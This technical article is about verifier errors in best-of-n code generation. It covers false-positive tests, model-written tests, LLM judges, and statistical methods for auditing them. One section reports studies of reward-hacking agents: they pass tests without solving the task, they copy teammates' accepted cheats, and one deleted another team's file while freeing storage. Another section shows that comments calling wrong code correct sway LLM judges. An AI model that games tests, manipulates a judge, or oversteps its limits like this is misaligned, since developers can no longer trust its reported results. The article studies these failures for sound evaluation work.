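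Some tasks test speed directly. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes one from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which a program must compare pairs of networks at least 5,000 times faster than a standard library does. A ratio like this depends less on the machine's speed than a limit in seconds does, but a program close to the threshold could still pass one run and fail the next.

The environment is everything around the program that affects the test, such as the operating system and the installed packages. OpenAI lists the operating system and the Python version among the causes of false failures in the original SWE-bench. Running the test again on the same setup usually gives the same wrong result. Evaluators can look for environment faults by running the known correct solutions first. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the research organisation's evaluations use only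 the 484 of 500 problems it has validated on its own infrastructure. Environment faults can also cause false positives, for example when a missing package makes the test program skip a test without reporting a failure.

### What passing tests leaves unmeasured

Even a test suite with none of these faults checks only how a program behaves. Developers also care whether others can read and maintain the code, and whether a change fits the rest of the project.

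METR estimated how much this matters by asking four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review patches by five models released between 2024 and 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR used that figure to adjust for how strict and inconsistent the reviews were. After the adjustment, about half of the model-written patches that passed the tests were still not good enough to merge into the project.

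The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: the patch did not properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. Patches rejected for the first two reasons are ordinary false positives, which better tests might have caught. A patch that works but is poorly written is a false positive only if "correct" means ready to merge. The same test suite therefore has lower precision, and a lower ceiling on accuracy after selection, for a developer who wants mergeable code than for one who only needs working code.

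These results probably make the patches look less useful than they would be in practice, because the agents had one attempt and could not respond to reviewers, as a human contributor normally would. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and newer models may do better.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, tries to include a maintainer's standards in the grade. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that experienced open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending more than 40 hours on each. The grader runs tests and style checks, limits which parts of the project a change may touch, and confirms that any tests the agent wrote fail on the unfixed code. A language model reviews qualities that are hard to test, such as readability, but it can also make mistakes. A solution scores zero if it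 fails any criterion marked as blocking. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

A test of a program's behaviour can miss a flaw in its code. One task was to write a new function that prints every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. This solution fails a blocking criterion even though its output is correct, because if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the remaining lines of these warnings will go to the wrong place.

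The second version of the benchmark, from October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the criteria test thoroughness. For example, if a bug report describes a mistake in one part of the code and the same mistake exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. These are average scores on the weighted criteria, not the share of changes a maintainer would merge.

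Human-written code is also an imperfect standard. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted. Cognition reports that its reviews often found subtle edge cases that the original change handled badly, and in one case a security vulnerability.

### Where one weak suite's false positives came from

Zhang measured how often a model's mistakes slipped through MBPP's original tests, and whether training on those tests taught the model to exploit them.

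Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, and flagged the tasks where programs passed the original tests but failed the extra tests in MBPP+. Zhang then trained copies of the model on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, rewarding some copies for passing the original tests and the others for passing the extra tests. Zhang registered the main analyses in advance, which prevents a researcher from picking the analysis with the most striking result.

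The false positives were concentrated on the tasks flagged before training. The number of flags on a task had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false-positive reward that task later produced, or 0.79 after controlling for difficulty. The false positive share was 43.8 percentage points higher on flagged tasks than on others.

Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and confirmed that only 48% were wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. Repeating the experiment with two other small models gave 45% and 63%. The extra tests therefore seem to reject some acceptable programs, and a study that treats MBPP+ as ground truth may overstate the original suite's false positive rate.

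The evidence suggests that the tests rewarded mistakes the models already made, and that training did not teach them new ones. The untrained models produced the same wrong outputs, and false positives did not become more common during training in any of the three models. The largest group of false positives contained 55 distinct wrong programs, none with signs of deliberate cheating. Zhang did not preregister this part of the analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the result about flagged tasks.

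Training on the weak tests also did little measurable harm. They inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but models trained with the extra tests were only 0.2 points more accurate on new tasks than models trained without them. Egashira and colleagues saw far greater damage when a single word could fool their grader on every question. The gaps in MBPP's tests differ from task to task, so a model probably learns less from them. Zhang's result covers only small models, short programs and brief training, and a stronger model might learn to exploit the gaps.

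### Agents that aim at the tests

Zhang's models made ordinary mistakes that weak tests missed. A capable agent may also look for a way to pass without doing the task. This is called reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

Reward hacking can make rare false positives common. Suppose a generator solves a task 20% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program and 1% of wrong ones. The ceiling on accuracy is 0.96. If the agent cheats on one in ten of the attempts that would otherwise be wrong, and every cheat passes, the false positive rate rises to about 11% and the ceiling drops to 0.70. This happens with the same tests because an agent that looks for gaps in them gets wrong programs accepted far more often than one that only makes ordinary mistakes.

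Instructions that emphasise the tests may encourage cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told the agents that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Agents in a search get similar information if their instructions include the rule for choosing among their attempts.

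Cheating also spread between agents that could see each other's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On a new problem with no shared work to copy, agents that had seen an accepted cheat still cheated more often (70%, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one). In a search where agents share their attempts, the false positive rate can therefore rise as the search goes on, and the success formula would overestimate accuracy.

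Cheating rates vary widely between current models. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a highest rate of 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

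Besides cheating on tests, these scenarios include tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using. The rates are also shares of all runs, whereas a verifier's false positive rate is a share of only the wrong candidates. The scenario rates indicate which models are more likely to cheat, but a developer can't use them directly as the false positive rate of a particular test suite.

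Even a low rate of cheating matters in a large search. If an agent cheats on 0.8% of attempts, independently each time, a search with 100 attempts has a 55% chance of including at least one cheat. At a rate of 8%, the chance is 57% with only ten attempts. If the search submits the highest-scoring candidate, one cheat that raises its own score can be selected, as in the speed example. If no honest attempt passes, a cheat that passes will be selected even if the search chooses at random among the accepted candidates.

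## Errors in tests and judgements produced by models

A developer who wants a newly reported bug fixed usually has no test for it. The project's existing tests cover other behaviour and probably all pass on the broken code. To run a best-of-n search for a fix, the developer must ask a model to write tests or to judge each candidate by reading it. Either way, the verifier may make the same mistakes as the generator.

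### When a model writes the tests

Tests are scarce even for well-studied problems. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) note in *Aletheia* that curated sets of competition problems often lack tests and that people cannot write enough by hand. Models can write many more, but their tests tend to miss cases. The right output is also hard to specify for open-ended tasks. Running tests also requires a working installation of the project, which can be difficult to automate for some compiled languages.

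Each test needs an expected result, and a model that misunderstands the task will get this wrong. Suppose the task is to remove every number that occurs more than once from a list, so that [1, 2, 2, 3] becomes [1, 3]. A model could take this to mean that one copy of each number should stay, and write:

```python
assert remove_repeated([1, 2, 2, 3]) == [1, 2, 3]
```

This test fails every correct program and passes every program based on the same misreading. Its true positive rate is zero, so generating more candidates will not help.

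A search normally generates its tests once and runs them on every candidate, so even a chance misreading of the task affects the whole search. If the model misreads the task on 30% of calls, a single set of tests ruins 30% of searches. Following the majority of five independently written sets would reduce this to 16%. But if the task's wording misleads the model on 60% of calls, using five sets raises the failure rate from 60% to 68%. The same is true of taking the majority of repeated votes from a judge.

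### Tests and a judge on the same patches

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared model-written tests with a model judge on SWE-bench Verified. Its generator, an agent built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, resolved 34.4% of the 500 issues with one attempt. With 26 attempts per issue, at least one attempt was correct for 64.4% of issues, so perfect selection would have added 30 percentage points.

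The first verifier was a separate agent trained to write tests. It explored the project, ran code and wrote a script of ten tests for each issue. The search kept the patches that did best on the project's existing tests, then chose the one that passed the most of the agent's tests.

The second verifier was a 14-billion-parameter judge that ran no code. Jain and colleagues trained it on 5,700 records of agents' attempts, half of them successful. It read the issue, the patch and the full record of the attempt, including the agent's thoughts, commands and outputs. Its score was P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)), where P(YES) and P(NO) are the probabilities it assigned to the answers YES (the patch is correct) and NO (the patch is incorrect).

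With 26 candidates, selecting by tests resolved 43.7% of the issues and selecting by the judge resolved 42.8%, a difference of four or five issues. Both methods had levelled off at less than a third of the possible gain.

Performance with the tests levelled off because most of them did not help to choose between patches. On most of the problems examined, fewer than 20% of the tests separated correct patches from wrong ones. This measure is strict, because it doesn't count a test that catches nearly all the wrong patches but lets one through. Still, many tests were faulty. Some passed on the original code, so they did not reproduce the bug. Others failed on the known correct fix, mainly because the tests themselves had bugs.

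Some tests passed at least one wrong patch while failing every correct one. Such tests were rare overall, but made up as many as 10% of the tests on a small number of problems. Even one can matter when few other tests distinguish correct patches from wrong ones. For example, if one of ten tests passes only the correct patch, another passes only the wrong patch, and the other eight give both the same result, the two patches tie.

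To find out what the judge relied on, Jain and colleagues trained versions of it with less information.

| Judge's input | Correct verdicts | Issues resolved, best of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full record | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Patch and record without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that the judge relied heavily on the agent's own remarks. In one case where the judge accepted a wrong patch, the passages that received the most attention inside the model included the agent's statement that the fix worked.

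The table supports a weaker conclusion. Removing the thoughts lowered performance by 1.4 points, while removing the whole record lowered it by 5.2. Most of the loss therefore came from removing the commands and outputs, which can contain real evidence, such as the result of a test the agent ran. But a judge that saw only the patch did 3.2 points better than a single attempt, so it had limited ability to assess the code itself.

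### The combined verifier

Jain and colleagues then added the two scores:

combined score = Topₙ(judge's score) + number of tests passed.

Topₙ keeps a judge's score if it is among the n highest for that issue. It replaces every other score with minus infinity, which removes those patches. Here n is the length of the shortlist, not the number of candidates. The search also runs the project's existing tests on the shortlisted patches.

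Suppose the search has three patches and a shortlist of two.

| Patch | Judge's score | Tests passed | Sum | On the shortlist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 8 | 8.85 | Yes |
| B | 0.30 | 8 | 8.30 | Yes |
| C | 0.05 | 9 | 9.05 | No |

Patch C has the highest sum, but the judge excludes it. Patches A and B tie on tests, so A wins because the judge scores it higher. The judge's score lies between 0 and 1, so it can break ties among shortlisted patches but cannot outweigh a test.

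The combined verifier resolved 51.0% of issues, achieving more than half of the gain that perfect selection would have given. The judge and the project's existing tests alone resolved 47.4%, so the model-written tests added 3.6 points despite their faults. Removing the shortlist lowered the result to 49.8%, a difference of only six issues, so the evidence that the shortlist helps is weak.

Writing more tests could be better value than writing more patches. With 16 patches per issue, the result was 47.6%. Five more patches raised it to 48.4%, while five more runs of the test-writing agent raised it to 49.3% and usually cost much less.

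These percentages date from 2025 and are far below current results. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0%, and two other models scored above 96%. A score of 97.0% means passing 485 of the 500 issues, so Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the 82 in which OpenAI had found serious faults. Some of those may be solvable despite the faults, but the model may also have seen some of the original fixes in training. Vals AI has archived the benchmark. Selection can add almost nothing to scores on it now, though it can still matter on harder tasks.

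### The case for model judges

A script of ten tests can give only eleven different scores, so many patches tie. A judge's finer score can separate them, as it did in the combined verifier.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues argue that a judge trained on execution results can also work where tests can't run, since it needs neither a test suite nor an installed project when it is used, and that it can give detailed feedback on long tasks. To test judges, they gave them lists of two to five programs by the same generator, only one of which passed every test. In the hardest lists, the best wrong program passed between 70% and 90% of the tests.

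Reasoning before answering did little to help small judges but was essential for judges with 14 billion parameters, especially on the hardest lists. Combining several sampled answers from the same judge helped only modestly.

### A false statement in the prompt

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Trap*, gave generators and verifiers the same wrong information. They added one false sentence to programming tasks and left the grading tests unchanged. In tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP, they guaranteed that the input was already sorted. In tasks from LiveCodeBench, a newer benchmark, they stated that inputs would have no more than 100 elements. They also made a version of each prompt with a harmless extra sentence, to check whether any addition would have the same effect.

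For each prompt, the generator wrote 64 candidates. A verifier model wrote tests from the same prompt, and the search submitted the candidate that passed the most tests. The study covered 11 combinations of benchmark and model, using five models. The false sentence lowered accuracy after selection in every combination, by 4 to 14 points and by 8.4 on average. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with and without the false sentence.

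| Benchmark | Coverage | Accuracy after selection | Correct candidate available but not chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 90.5% → 84.0% | 85.8% → 72.0% | 4.7% → 12.0% |
| MBPP | 78.7% → 78.7% | 74.7% → 68.7% | 4.0% → 10.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 91.2% → 88.4% | 86.4% → 80.3% | 4.8% → 8.2% |

On HumanEval+, about half of the loss came from tasks that no longer had a correct candidate, and half from worse selection. On MBPP, coverage did not change, so worse selection caused the whole loss. Searching through 64 candidates did not make up for the false sentence. On HumanEval+, the selected candidate was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 83.7% for a single candidate written from the original prompt.

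On HumanEval+, 41% of the list inputs that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote for its tests were unsorted under the original prompt, and 42% were unsorted with a harmless sentence added. Adding a false sentence cut the share to 22%, so fewer of the inputs could expose a program that works only on sorted lists.

To separate the effect on the tests from the effect on the candidates, He and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and removed the sentence only from the verifier's prompt. The search then missed correct candidates less often, by 2.9 to 7.9 points for three verifier models. One of these was GPT-4o-mini, while a Qwen model had written the candidates, so a verifier from another model family can still be affected by a mistake in the prompt. Writing more tests from the same prompt hardly helped. Going from five to 30 left the rate of missed candidates unchanged on HumanEval+ and lowered it by 2.6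 points on MBPP.

In one HumanEval task, a program must decide whether two lists can exchange numbers so that the first list contains only even ones. This is possible if the second list has at least as many even numbers as the first has odd ones. The search chose a program that found the first even number in the second list and assumed that every later number was even. This assumption can fail even when the list is sorted. Given [1, 3] and [2, 5], such a program counts two even numbers instead of one and wrongly answers yes. The verifier's tests did not expose the error, and the search passed over a correct program among the 64.

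He and colleagues also tried to recover the missed programs. They used a small statistical model to flag risky tasks, based on signs such as how many candidates tied for the top score. For those tasks, they generated extra candidates with a prompt that warned against relying on convenient assumptions. On HumanEval+ with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, choosing from the larger pool with the original verifier raised accuracy by 0.7 points. Adding a review by GPT-4o-mini, which checked each program for unjustified assumptions, raised it by 4.7 points. That is only about seven tasks, and the researchers picked a favourable setting from several they tried.

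The experiment is harsher than an ordinary misreading in one respect, because neither model misunderstood its instructions. The altered prompt allows a program to rely on sorted input. The closest real case is a user who gives wrong information, and the study does not estimate how often this happens.

### Comments, names and unused code

A judge that reads code can also react to features that have no effect on how the program runs. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected one correct and one wrong human-written solution to each of 200 competition problems in each of five programming languages. They removed the original comments, then added new ones, renamed variables or inserted unused functions, none of which affected whether a program was correct.

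The table shows the share of Python programs that two judges accepted.

| Change | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, wrong programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 64.2% | 19.3% |
| Comment calling the code correct | 92.2% | 49.0% | 82.8% | 34.7% |
| Variables renamed with random letters | 87.3% | 44.6% | 73.0% | 31.0% |
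| Comment suggesting a beginner wrote it | 79.6% | 29.0% | 53.2% | 13.2% |
| Comments misdescribing the task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 48.7% | 14.5% |

Comments suggesting that an expert wrote the code had smaller and less consistent effects. Adding eight unused functions to wrong Python programs raised the share that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted from 36.5% to 53.4%, but adding only one had no consistent effect across judges. The study did not test whitespace or indentation.

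In a search, these biases do most harm when wrong candidates have a feature the judge is biased towards and correct ones don't. Suppose only the wrong programs contain the comment calling them correct. With the Python figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate, t/f, then falls from 3.3 to 1.9. At a solve rate of 0.2, this lowers the ceiling on accuracy from 0.45 to 0.32.

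Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before giving its verdict. This cut the average effect of the changes on verdicts about wrong programs from 8.4 to 4.1 points, but lowered the judge's accuracy on unaltered programs from 71.6% to 66.8%. Larger judges were not always harder to mislead, since comments misdescribing the task affected GPT-4o more than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. All the judges are now old models, and newer ones may be less easily misled.

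### Judging its own answers or another model's

The easiest judge to set up is the generator itself. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested when this works, using 37 open models and nine benchmarks in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, but not code. Models judged their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. The researchers measured each pairing by its verifier gain, which is the judge's precision minus the accuracy of a single unchecked answer.

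Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from judging their own answers. They accepted a larger share of their own and their family's wrong answers, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families. Judges generally accepted more of a generator's wrong answers when its solutions were more like their own.

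Part of the reason may be that strong reasoning models already check their work as they write, so the mistakes that remain are ones the same model has already missed once. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

Generator strength also confounds the comparison between families. The cross-family figures average over many generators, so a strong judge's figure includes answers from much weaker models. Weaker models make mistakes that are easier to catch, and they have more room to improve. Some of the apparent benefit of using a judge from another family may therefore come from judging weaker generators. A direct test would keep the generator fixed and compare equally able judges from its own family and from others.

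Gains were also larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than for questions that depend on factual knowledge. Checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving one, but checking a fact requires much the same knowledge as recalling it.

Zhou and colleagues found that judges recognise fewer correct answers on hard problems. Based on individual cases, they suggest that this is because judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. The judge's own answer is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem, which leads it to reject a correct one. This comparison could also explain some false positives, because if the judge and the generator make the same mistake, their answers will match.

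How much a better judge helps depends on the problem's difficulty and the model that generated the answers. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as judges of answers from several generators. GPT-4o's advantage was largest on problems of medium difficulty with weak or medium generators. It shrank on very easy problems, where both judges recognised most correct answers, and on very hard ones, where neither judged well. It also shrank when the generator was the stronger Qwen2.5-72B, because both judges missed more of its mistakes. Even at the most favourable level of difficulty, judging Qwen2.5-72B's answers raised accuracy by only about ten points.

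## Measuring a verifier's error and bias

A verifier's published error rate seldom applies to another search, because it depends on the generator, the difficulty of the tasks and even the wording of the prompt. Developers therefore need to label a small pilot sample of tasks and candidates from their own search.

### Running a pilot

A pilot for a coding search could go like this:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from those the search will face.
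2. Have the generator write 16 candidates for each task, with the prompt and settings of the real search.
3. Run the verifier on every candidate and store the verdicts.
4. Label every candidate as correct or wrong with a reference check, such as a much larger test suite or an expert's review.
5. For each task, compute the true positive rate t and the false positive rate f.
6. Run the verifier again on the same candidates.

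Human labellers should not see the verifier's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model judge to check whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, and its labelling form displayed the judge's answer. The paper lists this as a weakness because it pulls the human labels towards the judge's answers.

When labels are expensive, a developer can label every accepted candidate and only some of the rejected ones. If the verifier accepts 100 of 1,000 candidates, the developer can label those 100 and a random 90 of the other 900, then estimate t and f by counting each labelled reject ten times. Labelling only the accepted candidates would give the verifier's precision but not t or f.

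The second run separates random error from persistent error. If a single run accepts 10% of wrong candidates, two runs will both accept 1% of them when all the errors are fresh and 10% when all are persistent. In general, the persistent share of the error is

(share accepted twice − f²) / (f − f²).

If both runs accept the same 5.3% of wrong candidates, just under half of the error is persistent. Iyengar fits this share separately for correct and wrong candidates, since a judge's verdicts may vary between runs for one group and not the other. The second run should use a different machine if possible, because an environment fault will otherwise look like a property of the candidate.

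### How many labels are enough

Suppose the verifier rejects all 300 wrong candidates in a pilot. If its false positive rate f were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that f is below about 1%. With no false positives among m wrong candidates, the 95% upper bound on f is roughly 3/m.

Hard tasks need a tighter bound on the false positive rate. At a solve rate of 2%, with t at 0.9, a bound of 1% guarantees a precision ceiling of only 0.65. A ceiling of 0.90 needs a bound of 0.2%, and confirming that bound takes about 1,500 wrong candidates with no false positives.

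The calculation assumes the 300 verdicts are independent. They rarely are, because wrong programs for the same task often share a mistake. If the pilot has ten wrong candidates from each of 30 tasks, and the ten from each task always get the same verdict, it contains only 30 independent observations and the bound is about 10%.

When results for the same task are partly correlated, the formula for correlated judges applies within each task. At the correlation of 0.53 that Gupta and Joshi report for one answer checker, eight candidates for the same task give as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The 300 wrong candidates then count as about 64 independent ones, which raises the bound from 1% to 4.6%. Labelling candidates for new tasks therefore usually gives more information than labelling more candidates for the same tasks.

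Choosing which candidates to label can also help, though not by much. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and drew 200 labels. When each group received labels in proportion to its size, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points, slightly better than the 2.8 points expected from a simple random sample. When every group received the same number of labels, the error was 4.56 points, because too many labels went to the small groups and too few to the large ones.

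*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found almost no benefit, on one dataset, from concentrating labels where the judge is uncertain. The best available signal, the spread of the judge's scores, explained only 2.5% of the variation in the judge's squared errors. Even ideal targeting would have reduced the variance of the final estimate by only about 1.5%.

### Pooled rates can hide a useless verifier

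Computing one value of t and one of f from all the candidates in a pilot can be misleading. Suppose half the tasks have a solve rate of 0.9 and half have 0.1, and a judge accepts every candidate for the easy tasks and rejects every candidate for the hard ones. The easy tasks supply 90% of the correct candidates and 10% of the wrong ones, so the pooled rates are t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. With the average solve rate of 0.5, these rates give a precision ceiling of 0.9, even though the judge doesn't separate correct candidates from wrong ones within any task.

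Selection only requires telling correct candidates from wrong ones for the same task, and this judge never does that. The search picks a candidate at random on the easy tasks and submits nothing on the hard ones, so its accuracy is 0.45, which is lower than it would be if the search submitted one unchecked candidate per task.

A milder version of this problem made Iyengar's forecast of the gain from extra judge calls on GPQA too high. The judges' true and false positive rates had rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.65 with question difficulty. The table compares forecasts of the gain from making nine calls instead of one.

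| Gain in accuracy (points) | 4 candidates | 16 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Forecast from pooled rates | 3.7 | 7.3 | 10.0 |
| Forecast from each pilot question's own rates | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

The better forecast applies the success formula to each pilot question separately and averages the results. A more flexible model of difficulty did not correct the pooled forecast, so the error came from treating difficulty and the judges' accuracy as unrelated.

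Pooling scores across issues can also overstate how well a verifier chooses between candidates for one issue. For one judge of SWE-bench patches, the probability that a correct patch outscored a wrong one was 0.79 when the two could come from different issues, but 0.75 when they came from the same issue. Part of the judge's apparent skill came from giving higher scores to patches for easy issues, which doesn't help it choose between patches for the same issue.

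However, separate rates for each task are noisy. A verifier that accepts 10% of wrong candidates will reject all eight in a sample of eight wrong candidates 43% of the time, so a measured rate of zero on a task is weak evidence that the true rate is zero. Iyengar uses empirical Bayes, which estimates how much the rates vary across tasks and pulls each task's estimate towards the typical value. On CodeContests, forecasts missed by 2.1 points on average with this adjustment, compared with 5.5 points using each task's raw rates.

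### Correcting a pass rate

A developer may have verdicts on thousands of unlabelled candidates and want to know what share of them is correct. The pass rate alone gives a biased answer. If a share θ of the candidates is correct, the verifier accepts tθ + f(1 − θ) of them. Solving for θ gives

θ = (pass rate − f) / (t − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for screening tests. With a pass rate of 0.30, t at 0.90 and f at 0.05, the corrected share is 0.25/0.85, or 0.294, because the false positives and false negatives almost cancel. With the same verifier and a pass rate of 0.07, the corrected share is 0.024, and about two-thirds of the passing candidates are wrong.

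*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at Pinterest, where a model labels a daily sample of posts to estimate how often users see content that breaks the rules. Such content is rare, so false positives cause most of the bias. As a rule of thumb, Pinterest applies the correction once f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. It estimates the error rates on posts sampled the same way as the daily posts, because a convenient set of labelled examples may be easier or harder to judge than those posts.

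The correction becomes unstable and can produce impossible values when the verifier is poor at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones, because t − f is then small and dividing by it magnifies sampling error. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the judge's error rates for a film catalogue was estimated from three labelled examples, so the estimate could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Three of the four corrected figures fell below zero.

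Choi and colleagues calculated when calibrating a judge takes fewer human labels than labelling a random sample of answers. They tested eight models as judges of one another. On the MMLU-Pro questions, only six of the 56 pairings saved labels, and on a harder benchmark with images none did. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have taken four times as many labels as labelling a random sample. GPT-5.5 was right about 80% of the time, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored nearly as well. The calculation also undercounts the labels needed to calibrate a judge, because it leaves out those used to find enough correct and wrong examples.

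Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that doesn't need t and f. It starts from the accuracy of a random labelled sample, then adjusts for any difference between that sample's pass rate and the pass rate of all the candidates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a general form, which in this notation is

estimate = accuracy in sample + λ × (overall pass rate − pass rate in sample).

Suppose 29% of the labelled candidates are correct and 31% pass, while 30% of all candidates pass. The sample seems to contain slightly too many good candidates, so with λ = 1 the estimate drops to 28%. With λ = 0, the verifier has no influence and the estimate stays at 29%. A version called PPI++ chooses λ from the data to minimise the estimate's variance, so a poor verifier gets little weight.

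The table compares the standard error of each method's estimate, in percentage points, for 340 random labels and 10,000 separate unlabelled candidates, of which 29.4% are correct. The figures are for t = 0.9 and assume that candidates are independent.

| Method | Good verifier (f = 0.05) | Poor verifier (f = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
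| Prediction-powered, best λ | 1.4 | 2.3 |

With the good verifier, either method beats using the labels alone. With the poor one, the Rogan–Gladen correction more than doubles the error.

A new generator calls for a new pilot with either the Rogan–Gladen correction or prediction-powered inference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that prediction-powered inference needs new labels for each generator, whereas with the Rogan–Gladen correction a developer can in principle measure t and f once and reuse them. But the false positive rate can change greatly with the generator, as it did on HumanEval.

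### Winners need their own audit

Neither method can use labels from ordinary candidates to estimate the accuracy of the ones the search submits. Under a pass-or-fail check, every submitted candidate has passed, so the winners' pass rate is 1. The Rogan–Gladen correction then gives

(1 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 1.12,

or 112% correct. The rates of 0.90 and 0.05 describe candidates before selection. Among winners, the verifier has accepted every correct candidate and every wrong one, so both rates are 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. Prediction-powered inference fails less visibly. With λ = 1 and labels from unselected candidates, it returns 0.294 + (1 − 0.30), or 99% correct, whatever the truth is.

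Labelling a random sample of accepted candidates doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose half the tasks have a solve rate of 0.568 and half have 0.02, which gives the same overall pass rate of 0.30. Among all accepted candidates, 88% are correct, because most of them come from the easier tasks. But a search submits only one candidate per task, so half of the submissions come from the hard tasks. With many candidates per task, the submitted candidates are correct 96% of the time on the easier tasks and 27% of the time on the hard ones, or 61% overall.

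The reliable method is to draw new tasks at random, run the complete search on each, and label each submitted candidate as correct or incorrect. If 170 of 200 are correct, the search is right about 85% of the time, give or take five points. These runs have to use the same n and selection rule as the real search. This requirement matters most when the search submits the top-scoring candidate, because the top-scoring candidate of 100 may have flaws that the top-scoring candidate of five rarely has.

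### Forecasting a larger search

A developer often wants to know how accurate best-of-n search would be with thousands of candidates per task before paying for them. Iyengar tested two ways of predicting this from a pilot. One estimates the solve rates and error rates and puts them into the success formula. The other fits a power law to the accuracy seen at small n and extrapolates. The table shows each method's average error, in percentage points, over all values of n larger than those in the pilot.

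| Quantity forecast | Largest n | Success formula | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code, simulated verifier | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| CodeContests, public tests | 8,192 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| HumanEval, original tests | about 128 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, judge with a cut-off | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, judge's top score | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics and code, coverage only | 8,192 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

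The simulated verifier and the coverage forecasts used 32 candidates per task. The formula improved most on a power law where false positives make accuracy level off, because a power law keeps predicting growth. The largest gain should be discounted somewhat, since the simulated verifier satisfied the formula's assumptions. With real tests, the advantage was less than a point. Iyengar also reports the variant of the formula judged most suitable in each case, and a developer would not always know which variant that is.

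Curve fitting did better for coverage, which has no verifier error to model, and for choosing the top score. A forecast of the top score depends on the few highest-scoring candidates, and a pilot contains hardly any of them. When Iyengar replaced the observed extreme scores with those of a normal distribution, the forecast went from five points too high to seven points too low. This sensitivity is a practical consequence of the theorem that small searches do not determine the accuracy of large ones.

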